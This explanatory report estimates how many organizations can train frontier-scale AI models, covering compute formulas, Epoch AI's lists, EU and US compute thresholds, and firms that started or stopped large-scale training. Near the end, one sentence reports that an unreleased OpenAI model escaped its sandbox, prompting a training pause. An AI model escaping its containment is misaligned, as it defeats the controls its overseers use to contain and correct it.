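# Growth in the number of organizations able to train frontier-scale AI models

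## What counts as being able to train a frontier-scale model

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models of their time. Training one requires a very large computation, usually on thousands of specialized chips over several months, and few organizations have done it. Their number changes as costs change. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a study of how regulators can use the size of a training run, points out that cheaper chips and more efficient methods let actors with fewer resources reach a level that was previously limited to the richest. But the largest training runs also keep growing, so an organization that could afford last year's largest run may not be able to afford this year's.

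If only three or four developers can build a model with some hazardous ability, their own caution, or rules that bind them, can keep the model out of circulation for a while. Their caution protects people much less if dozens of others can build the same thing a year later.

### Training and training compute

Most frontier models are large language models, which consist of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure called the architecture. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of text to improve later predictions.

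Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) divides training into two stages. Pre-training is next-token prediction at massive scale, which gives the model its grasp of language and most of its knowledge of the world. The model does not yet follow instructions. Post-training covers everything after that. In this stage, the Llama team tunes the model on example instructions and on human judgments of its answers, teaches it to use tools, and improves its coding and reasoning.

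Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A chip's speed is the number of operations it can perform per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an NVIDIA A100, a chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, which would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. A thousand of these chips running at top speed would take about a year to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP.

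Anyone who knows a language model's size and the amount of text in its training can estimate its training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which computes how to change each parameter, takes about twice as many, or 4N. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) uses this estimate and leaves out a term that depends on how much text the model reads at once, which is small unless the stretches of text are very long.

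The largest Llama 3 model, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an expert study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) redid the calculation with the omitted term included and got 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. They also describe a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and the share of top speed that the chips achieve, typically 20% to 60%. Meta used 16,384 chips with a top speed near 10^15 FLOP per second each. At 40% of that speed, the run would have taken about 67 days, which is in line with the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as normal for a leading model.

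For a mixture-of-experts model, N in the formula must be the number of active parameters, meaning those used to process a given token. A dense model such as Llama 3.1 405B uses every parameter for every token, but a mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The formula estimates arithmetic, and unused experts perform none for that token. For example, a hypothetical model with 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for any one token, would need about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. Using all 600 billion parameters in the formula would give 5.4 × 10^25, which is fifteen times too high. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses active parameters for the open models in its comparison.

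There is less agreement about whether to count post-training compute. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1%. The largest addition they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14%. For the most advanced models, the European Commission tells developers in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) to include fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic training data, but to leave out exploratory research and evaluations. The 1% figure is now less reliable. A year after Heim and Koessler, Erben and colleagues found that pre-training compute had become a poorer guide to capability since the arrival of models specialized in reasoning, and that, apart from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the makers of those models had not disclosed how they divided their compute. Including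 post-training has little effect on most counts, because the thresholds are a factor of ten apart, but it can determine whether a model close to a threshold is counted.

### Three questions with different answers

"How many organizations can train a frontier model?" can mean at least three things.

The number of organizations able to train a frontier-scale model can mean the number that have trained a model with more than a fixed amount of compute. Lawmakers favor this definition because a developer can work out how much compute a model will use before training starts. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, according to *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way. A legislature or agency can change such a threshold, and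 the European Commission must adjust the EU's when technology requires it, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. But if a threshold stays fixed while training runs grow, the number of organizations that have ever crossed it can only rise.

The number of organizations able to train a frontier-scale model can also mean the number that have a model performing at a fixed level. That level is usually GPT-4's, which OpenAI released in March 2023. A model is GPT-4-class if it does at least as well as the original GPT-4 on a stated measure, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. The measure has to be stated because models rank differently on different tests. For example, Meta compared Llama 3.1 405B with GPT-4o, OpenAI's stronger model of 2024. Llama scored higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (96.8 against 96.1), but lower on GPQA, a set of difficult science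 questions (51.1 against 53.6). Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level, so this count can rise even when nobody buys more chips.

Frontier-scale can also be defined relative to the largest training run at the time, so that the threshold rises as the frontier moves. A model then counts if its training used at least a certain fraction of that run's compute, normally a tenth. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a forecasting paper, calls these "frontier-connected thresholds", and Erben and colleagues suggest using a tenth as one way to make a legal threshold adjust automatically.

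Other uses of the word "frontier" are less helpful for counting organizations. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a database from a research institute that tracks AI training, defines a frontier model as one that ranked in the top ten by training compute when it was released. The top ten stays the same size however many organizations train models just below the cutoff. Sexton's memo uses the looser criterion of representing the state of the art, and names seven models from seven different developers as the frontier of May 2026.

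A hypothetical example shows how much the three counts can differ. Five developers, A to E, have each trained one large model. A's run is the largest so far, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the frontier-relative cut-off is 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25 FLOP? | GPT-4-class? | Within a factor of ten of the largest run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × 10^26 | yes | yes | yes |
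| B | 8 × 10^25 | yes | yes | yes |
| C | 2 × 10^25 | yes | no | no |
| D | 6 × 10^24 | no | yes | no |
| E | 4 × 10^24 | no | yes | no |
| Total | | 3 | 4 | 2 |

C trained early, with methods that were inefficient by later standards, and fell short of GPT-4 despite its compute. D and E came later and reached GPT-4's level with less compute. So C passes only the compute test, while D and E pass only the capability test. If A then trains a new model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the first two totals stay at 3 and 4, but the last drops from 2 to 1, even though B can still do everything it could before.

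Something close to this happened to models the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI estimates that Google's earlier Gemini 1.0 Ultra was trained with roughly 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which made Meta's model comfortably frontier-scale when it came out in July 2024. The following year, xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That raised the cut-off to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and a developer with nothing larger than Llama 3.1 405B would have fallen out of the leading group within months.

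Forecasts also depend on whether the threshold is fixed or relative to the largest training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that the yearly number of new models above a fixed compute threshold will keep rising, while the number within a factor of ten of the largest run will stay roughly steady.

### Models, developers and adapted models

Those projections are for models, and one developer can release many. In mid-2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accounted for 19 of the 33 entries on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP. Another release from any of them would lengthen the list without adding an organization able to train such models. Some entries may not be separate pre-training runs. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 are listed separately, though Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built them on an existing large model.

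The list also does not fully separate compute from capability. Many developers publish neither the size of their models nor the amount of training data, and for several of those models Epoch AI infers the compute from test scores, which measure capability.

For counting purposes, a developer is an organization that trains a model from scratch. Many more organizations adapt another organization's model, which is easy when the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and modify its parameters. By the formula above, training Llama 3.1 405B on another one billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute Meta used for pre-training. The adapted model may perform about as well as the original, but its maker has shown only that it can download and adjust a strong model.

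There is no natural point at which adaptation becomes training. Under the European Commission's indicative threshold, whoever modifies a model takes on the legal duties of its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the EU's systemic-risk threshold even without counting the original training. The Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present. Its term "provider" also differs slightly from "developer", because a company that pays another to train a model and sells it under its own name is legally the provider.

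Distillation falls between the two. A developer trains its own model, possibly from scratch, on the outputs of a stronger one. The Commission leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model. That is reasonable for measuring the new run, but a developer with a modest compute figure may still have relied heavily on someone else's large training run. A developer that reaches GPT-4-class performance this way might not have managed it alone.

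### Having trained a model and being able to train one

An organization's ability to train a frontier-scale model is harder to observe than the models it has published. A count of published models misses organizations that have the hardware but no large model to their name. For example, Epoch AI looked for large models among the recent releases of seven companies that it knew had enough hardware to train at scale, including Microsoft, but none of the 33 models on the resulting list is Microsoft's. The count also misses organizations that train in secret, and it includes those that trained a large model once but have since lost the people or chips to do it again.

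Hardware and the money to pay for it are the easiest requirements for outsiders to estimate, but they are not sufficient. Computing also costs more than the figure for the final run suggests, because a developer normally pays for many experiments before committing to a large run. Heim and Koessler's cost estimates exclude staff and all compute beyond pre-training.

Preparing training data takes a lot of labor. Meta's team collected about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, compared with 1.8 trillion for Llama 2. It wrote its own software to extract text from web pages, removed duplicates by URL, document and line, and trained classifiers to select good-quality pages. To choose the proportions of general text, mathematics, code and other languages, it trained several small models on each candidate mixture and used them to predict how a large model would perform. The team credits its gains mainly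 to better and more varied data and to larger scale, and says the architecture differs little from earlier Llama models.

Engineering experience matters because large runs can fail in ways that small ones do not. According to Erben and colleagues, some piece of hardware breaks about every thirty minutes at the scale of 100,000 chips, and the run has to keep going despite such failures. Meta chose a dense design over a mixture of experts, and a fairly simple post-training procedure, because the alternatives were less stable or harder to scale. Results from small models also do not always hold for large ones. When Meta ended the training of an 8-billion-parameter model with selected mathematics problems, the model's score on one test rose by 24%, but the same step did almost nothing for the 405-billion-parameter model. Meta published that result, but a newcomer still needs staff who can recognize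 the next such case during an expensive run, and people who have already worked on a run of that size are the most likely to do so.

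## Counts of models and developers above fixed compute thresholds

For most developers, the models they have already trained are the only public evidence of what they can train. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models from twelve developers as trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It had also found 22 other models that it thought were probably below that threshold but could not rule out.

The threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about half the compute used to train the original GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A training run at the threshold cost tens of millions of dollars on 2025 hardware, according to Epoch AI's database page. At a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, an earlier Epoch AI survey found only two models in 2020, but developers released more than 40 in 2023 alone.

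### How Epoch AI searched

Epoch AI began with the recent releases of leading developers, and reviewed every recent release from seven companies that it knew had enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, NVIDIA and ByteDance. It checked the other developers in its database more briefly.

Epoch AI then used test scores to find developers it might have overlooked. It was confident that three models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP: the original GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, and Inflection-2, from the American start-up Inflection. It examined every model that scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring of the three on tests such as MMLU, which covers dozens of academic subjects. It also went through the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models.

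Epoch AI set a lower bar for examining models from Chinese developers. On two leaderboards that focus on China, it examined every model that scored above models known to be just under the threshold, such as Meta's Llama 3 70B. It was therefore more likely to examine a borderline model from an obscure Chinese developer than a similar one from elsewhere.

A search by test score works best for models that were trained efficiently. If a little-known company used 10^25 FLOP on a badly planned training run and produced a mediocre model, the model would not have stood out on a leaderboard. The search also covers only models that their developers have disclosed. Both gaps make the list too short by an unknown amount.

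Video generators have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, which Meta reported was trained with slightly under 10^25 FLOP. Users preferred the output of OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 to Movie Gen's, and both companies had plenty of hardware, so Epoch AI listed both models. It put two Chinese video models, Kling and Seedance, among the 22 uncertain cases. It listed no image generators, partly because Recraft V3 ranked near the top even though its developer probably could not afford a training run of this size. A search of audio, biology and game-playing models also found none above the threshold.

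Epoch AI does not count versions built on a model already on the list. For example, the many adaptations of Llama 3.1 405B do not add to the total.

### From 33 models to twelve developers

The list has no developer column, but the model names identify the developers. In the table below, the precision labels are Epoch AI's, and the last column gives the year each developer announced its first listed model.

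| Developer | Models | Largest estimate (FLOP) | Precision of that estimate | First model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 | low | 2023 |
| Google | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 | low | 2023 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 | speculative | 2024 |
| Meta | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 | high | 2024 |
| xAI | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 | high | 2024 |
| Zhipu | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 | low | 2024 |
| Mistral | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | low | 2024 |
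| Inflection | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | high | 2023 |
| ByteDance | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 | high | 2024 |
| NVIDIA | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 | high | 2024 |
| Huawei | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 | high | 2025 |
| Aramco | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 | low | 2024 |

Seven of the twelve developers are American. ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei are Chinese, Mistral is French, and Aramco is the Saudi state oil company. Meta's largest entry, Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training when Epoch AI listed it, but Llama 3.1 405B would put Meta on the list anyway.

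When models are dated by announcement, the list grows from 4 at the end of 2023 to about two dozen at the end of 2024, about 30 in April 2025 and 33 by mid-2025. Some models could be counted in a different year, such as o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 but released the following April. The pace roughly matches Epoch AI's own summary, which gives an average of about two new models a month in 2024.

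The number of developers with a model above the threshold rose from three at the end of 2023 (OpenAI, Google and Inflection) to eleven at the end of 2024 and twelve by mid-2025. In the first half of 2025, the list gained about ten models, most of them from developers already on it. Huawei was the only new developer.

Twelve is also a cumulative total, and some of these developers have since given up training large models.

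### Three ways to estimate training compute

Epoch AI has compute figures for 25 of the 33 models. Inflection reported the figure for Inflection-2 in its announcement, but Epoch AI worked out nearly all the other figures itself.

The most reliable method estimates training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. Epoch AI used it for Llama 3.1 405B, NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, ByteDance's Doubao-pro, Zhipu's GLM-4 and Huawei's Pangu Ultra, and rated all the estimates as high-precision. Several of these models have open weights, which helps because anyone can check their size.

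When the developer has not disclosed those numbers, researchers can instead estimate training compute from the hardware and the length of the run. Epoch AI did this for GPT-4. For xAI's Grok-2, it combined the available hardware and the training time with public statements by xAI and its founder, Elon Musk.

Researchers can also estimate a model's training compute from its cost, without knowing how much hardware was used. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI used the training cost and the rate that Scaleway, a French cloud company, charged for chips. Suppose a developer spent $20 million renting chips at $2.50 an hour. That buys 8 million chip-hours, or 2.88 × 10^10 seconds of computing. If each chip has a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and achieves 40% of it, the run comes to about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. At 30%, it comes to 8.6 × 10^24, which is under the threshold. Developers rarely publish the percentage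 they achieved.

Anthropic has said only that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI concluded that the model used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, and recorded an estimate of 3.4 × 10^25, near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

For developers that disclose even less, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. More compute generally means better scores, so a model's scores give some indication of how much went into it. The procedure has three steps:

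1. Collect benchmark scores for models whose compute is known and for the models in question.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve that relates score to compute, using the models whose compute is known.
3. Read off the compute that corresponds to the unknown model's score on each benchmark, and take the median.

In its simplest form, such a curve is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(x − b)))

where s is the score as a fraction of the maximum, x is the base-10 logarithm of the compute, a sets how steep the curve is, and b is the value of x at which a model gets half marks. Solving for x gives the estimate:

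x = b + (1/a) × ln(s / (1 − s))

High benchmark scores are hard to interpret because a few more correct answers can greatly change the compute estimate. With a = 2 in the formula, a rise in score from 85% to 90% multiplies the estimated compute by 1.7, while a rise from 90% to 95% multiplies it by 2.4.

Another problem is that better training methods let newer models reach the same score with less compute, so a curve fitted to older models would overestimate the compute used to train newer ones. To limit this error, Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It did not apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models it was estimating, or to reasoning models such as o1, which use extra compute when they answer questions.

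That left eight models with no figure: GPT-4.1, o1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3. Epoch AI listed them because they performed at least as well as some comparable model and their developers had the hardware for a large run. That reasoning is plausible but is weak evidence about any one model, since better methods could produce the same performance with less compute. All eight come from OpenAI or Google. Without them, the list would shrink to 25 models but still include twelve developers.

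### How errors affect the counts

Epoch AI tested the benchmark method on models whose compute it already knew. It left one model out, fitted the curves to the others, and compared the resulting estimate with the true figure.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate divided by true figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
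| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |

Epoch AI also left out all three Llama 3 models at once and estimated each one. Across all tests, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0.

An error of that size can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below 10^25, but the benchmark method put it at 1.5 × 10^25. The method also put the mid-sized Llama 3 model at 2.0 × 10^25 instead of 6.3 × 10^24 when Epoch AI left out the whole family. In five test cases the true figure was below the threshold, and the method moved two of them above it. It never moved a model from above to below. With so few cases this may be chance, but it suggests that the method is more likely to wrongly add models to the list than to miss them.

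Several entries are close enough to the threshold for this to matter. Epoch AI estimated both Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro from benchmarks, at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP each. If those figures were too high by the average factor, each model's true training compute would be about 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and neither would belong on the list. Some of the 22 uncertain models could also be above the threshold. If all of them were, the total would be 55 instead of 33.

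Judgment also affects the counts. Inflection said Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But Inflection-2.5 outperformed Inflection-2 on a range of benchmarks, so Epoch AI assumed it had used at least as much compute as the older model and entered it at exactly 10^25 FLOP.

The number of developers is less sensitive to such errors. Seven of the twelve have at least one model with a high-precision estimate. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not, but each has several models on the list, some well above the threshold, so only a series of large errors in the same direction would remove any of these developers from the count. Only Mistral and Aramco depend entirely on a rough estimate fairly close to the threshold. A cautious count would therefore be ten developers, with two more probable.

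Raising the threshold has a larger effect. At 2 × 10^25 FLOP, Inflection, NVIDIA, Huawei and Aramco would drop out, leaving eight developers. At 3 × 10^25, Mistral and ByteDance would also drop out, leaving six, half of those above 10^25.

### Counts since mid-2025

A more recent source is the table behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one measure of capability. The summer 2026 version includes training compute where Epoch AI has an estimate. The table covers models with benchmark results, so many large models from the older list are absent or have no compute figure, but it adds three above 10^25 FLOP: xAI's Grok 4, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Together the two sources give 36 models.

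Alibaba would be the thirteenth developer. Epoch AI estimates Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP but labels the figure speculative. Under Epoch's definition, this means the true amount could be up to 30 times larger or smaller.

Four other companies are just below the threshold:

| Developer | Model | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 6.8 × 10^24 |
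| Amazon | Nova Pro | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 |

DeepSeek would need only 3% more compute to qualify. Halving the threshold to 5 × 10^24 would include all four and raise the number of developers to seventeen. A model just below the threshold can be highly capable. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores almost the same on the index as GPT-5, though Epoch AI's compute estimate for GPT-5 is nearly seven times higher.

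Far fewer developers have passed 10^26 FLOP. The table lists three models above that level, from two developers: xAI's Grok 3 (17 February 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (ten days later) and xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025). This was slightly later than Epoch AI had projected in its earlier survey, which put the largest models at that level in 2024 if compute kept growing fourfold a year.

Anthropic may be a third developer above the threshold. The mid-2025 list put Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but that figure came from a chain of guesses about how much larger the model was than Anthropic's earlier ones. Epoch AI's likely range was 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which spans the threshold. The newer table gives no figure for the model.

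Even the three clearer cases are uncertain. The mid-2025 list put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the newer table puts it at 3.8 × 10^26, about six times as much, so the revised estimate alone moved OpenAI above the 10^26 threshold. Epoch AI lowered its estimate for Grok 3 from 4.6 × 10^26 to 3.5 × 10^26 and now labels it "likely", meaning accurate to within a factor of ten. GPT-4.5 has the same label, and Grok 4's figure is speculative. If each estimate were too high by its full margin of error, none of the three models would be above 10^26.

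The table has compute estimates for only six models released in 2026, all of them open-weight models below 10^25 FLOP from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Xiaomi and NVIDIA. It has no estimates for closed models released that year, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, which are among the most capable models in the table. Developers very probably did train models above 10^25 FLOP in the first half of 2026, although the table shows none, because companies with far more hardware than in 2023 were releasing much stronger models.

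The figures are missing because the leading developers do not publish the information needed to estimate compute directly, and benchmark scores are no longer a good substitute. For example, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a sixth of the figure for GPT-4.5, yet it scores 150 on the capabilities index against GPT-4.5's 138. Inferring compute from these scores would wrongly rank GPT-5 above GPT-4.5. Much of the improvement in reasoning models comes from post-training and from longer reasoning at the time of use, and outsiders can see little of either.

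Other evidence also suggests that the largest training runs are missing from public data. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, by then more than a year old, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Had that trend continued after Grok 4, the largest run would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026. Growth may have slowed, and the low estimate for GPT-5 is some reason to think that developers shifted their effort elsewhere. But without compute figures for the leading models of 2026, it is impossible to tell a slowdown from a lack of disclosure.

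Missing compute estimates are easy to overlook in Epoch AI's charts. Its database held more than 3,600 models in October 2026, but its documentation explains that each chart leaves out models without an estimate for the quantity shown. A closed frontier model can therefore be in the database but missing from a chart of training compute. Epoch AI has also narrowed its definition of a frontier model from the top ten by training compute at release to the top five, a ranking that depends on the same missing estimates.

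The counts of thirteen developers above 10^25 FLOP and two or three above 10^26 are best read as counts of those that outsiders can identify. The first is probably close to the true number, because the companies that stopped disclosing their compute were already on the list. The second is more doubtful; for example, Google has no model with a published estimate above 10^26, but that may reflect what Google discloses more than what it has trained.

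### How legal definitions change the number

Governments can require developers to report training compute that outsiders can only estimate. Under the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will, so the Commission may hear of a model before the public does. The Commission must then publish a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risk.

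Such a list can be longer or shorter than Epoch AI's. A provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its compute, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. The Act also covers only models on the EU market. If Aramco and the four Chinese developers sold none of their listed models there, the number of developers would fall from thirteen to eight.

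The duties for these models took effect in August 2025, but the Act as adopted gave providers until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market. That later deadline covers every model that had been released when Epoch AI drew up its mid-2025 list.

The number of signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a poor substitute for a count of developers above a compute threshold, because signing is voluntary and developers of much smaller models can also sign. Meta, which had trained Llama 3.1 405B, declined to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

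In the United States, the usual threshold has been 10^26 FLOP. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, trace it to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the first use of a compute threshold in government policy. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, the AI Diffusion Framework, a later set of federal rules, used the same figure to define "controlled models".

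President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, four weeks before xAI introduced Grok 3. Epoch AI's data therefore include no model above the order's threshold that was released while the order was in force. But the order covered development as well as release, and xAI had presumably done much of Grok 3's training by the time it was revoked. A count based on reports to the government could have included xAI while a count of public models was still zero.

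Adding a second condition to a compute threshold can reduce the number of models it covers. When State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024, it covered models above 10^26 operations. The version the legislature passed also required the compute to have cost more than $100 million, as Pistillo and colleagues describe. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

The cost condition would have excluded more models as computing became cheaper. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI's mid-2025 estimate of its compute is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the cost was $30 million, 10^26 FLOP at the same price per FLOP would cost about $83 million, so a model of that size would have passed the compute test but failed the cost test and not been covered, even at 2024 prices. This is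 only an illustration because the compute estimate is rough.

California's later law, SB 53, signed in 2025, has a revenue condition instead. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, but reserves its heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up with billions from investors and no product to sell could train a model well above the compute threshold and still avoid those duties. Aramco's revenue is far above the revenue threshold, but its one model on Epoch AI's list used about a ninth of the required compute.

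Rules on modified models could in principle add many more companies to the count, but the thresholds have been high, as with the EU's one-third rule. SB 1047 would have applied to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with less compute than that. The original model also had to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the largest open-weight model with a figure in Epoch AI's 2026 table is Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25. On those figures, outside companies had no covered model to download and modify.

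## Organizations that started or stopped training large models

Thirteen developers have trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP. The count includes any developer that has passed this threshold, even if it did so once in 2023 and has trained nothing since. At least ten of the thirteen released new models in 2026: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, NVIDIA, Zhipu, Alibaba, ByteDance and Mistral. Inflection has stopped competing to build large models. It is less clear whether Huawei and Aramco are still competing, because each has only one model above the threshold, Huawei's from 2025 and Aramco's from 2024.

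A new release does not prove that a developer still trains above the threshold. Zhipu released GLM-5 in February 2026, after training the model, which has 40 billion active parameters, on 28.5 trillion tokens. That took about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of Epoch AI's rough estimate for Zhipu's largest earlier model. This is Zhipu's best-documented recent run, and it would not have put the company on the list. GLM-5 still came close to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of test scores, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

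### Companies that gave up large-scale training

Inflection raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 and released Inflection-2.5 on 7 March 2024. Twelve days later, Microsoft hired two of its three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its staff. Reuters reported that Microsoft also paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's models. Inflection said it would now build custom models for businesses. In November 2024, its new chief executive, Sean White, said it was no longer trying to compete with the companies building the next generation of models.

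Two other American start-ups made similar deals within five months. Adept, which was building software agents on its own models, lost its chief executive and several other founders to Amazon in June 2024. It said that continuing to train its own foundation models would have taken much of its attention away to fundraising. In August, the founders of Character.AI, which makes chatbots with invented personalities, returned to Google, and Google licensed the company's technology. Character.AI said that many more pre-trained models had become available since it started, so it would rely more on other developers' models and focus on post-training and its product.

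In September 2024, the German company Aleph Alpha turned to software that helps firms and governments use models from any developer. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, told Bloomberg that having a European language model was no longer enough of a business. In China, Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI stopped trying to train the largest models in January 2025, and part of its team moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba. Lee argued that only the biggest technology companies could afford to keep training at that scale. His company had reported training its last leading model, Yi-Lightning, on 2,000 H100 chips in about a month, for some $3 million. If the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, the training took roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Another Chinese start-up, Baichuan, narrowed its business to medicine in 2025 and built its medical model Baichuan-M2 on one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

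Of these six companies, only Inflection had a model above 10^25 FLOP, so correcting for exits would remove only one developer from the list. The number of companies trying to train general-purpose models fell by more than that. The companies gave fairly similar reasons for stopping. Pre-training had become expensive, and they could license or download good models from other developers. Founders have an interest in presenting a retreat as a strategy, but several of these companies later used other developers' models, which fits the reasons they gave.

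Some of the expertise moved to larger companies. In August 2025, Suleyman's division at Microsoft introduced MAI-1-preview, a model it had trained from scratch on about 15,000 H100 chips. Before the Inflection deal, Microsoft had plenty of hardware but no model on Epoch AI's list. Inflection's exit probably helped a much richer company start training large models, so it may not have reduced the number of capable organizations.

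Amazon's purchase of talent had a less lasting result. The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models*, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon has closed the laboratory it set up after the Adept deal and stopped active development of most of its Nova models, including the flagship Nova Premier. Existing customers can still use them. Amazon has moved resources to another research group, led by the roboticist Pieter Abbeel, and planned to present a new foundation model at its re:Invent conference in late 2026. It is also one of the largest investors in Anthropic and OpenAI, so it has less need to train a leading model of its own than most companies of its size. Amazon counts as an active developer for now, but it would not after a year without a new model.

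A gap between releases is weak evidence that a developer has stopped training large models. Meta released its first Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025 and its next flagship, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. A rule that dropped every developer without a new flagship in twelve months would have removed Meta for three days. A deliberate pause may not mean an exit either. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI released two new models three months later.

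### New developers in China, the United States and France

China gained more serious developers in this period than it lost. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up whose investors include Alibaba, released Kimi K2 in July 2025. The model has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and Moonshot trained it from scratch on 15.5 trillion tokens. Kimi K3 followed a year later with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the software developer Simon Willison's blog. Training compute depends on the active parameters, so the total is a poor measure of it.

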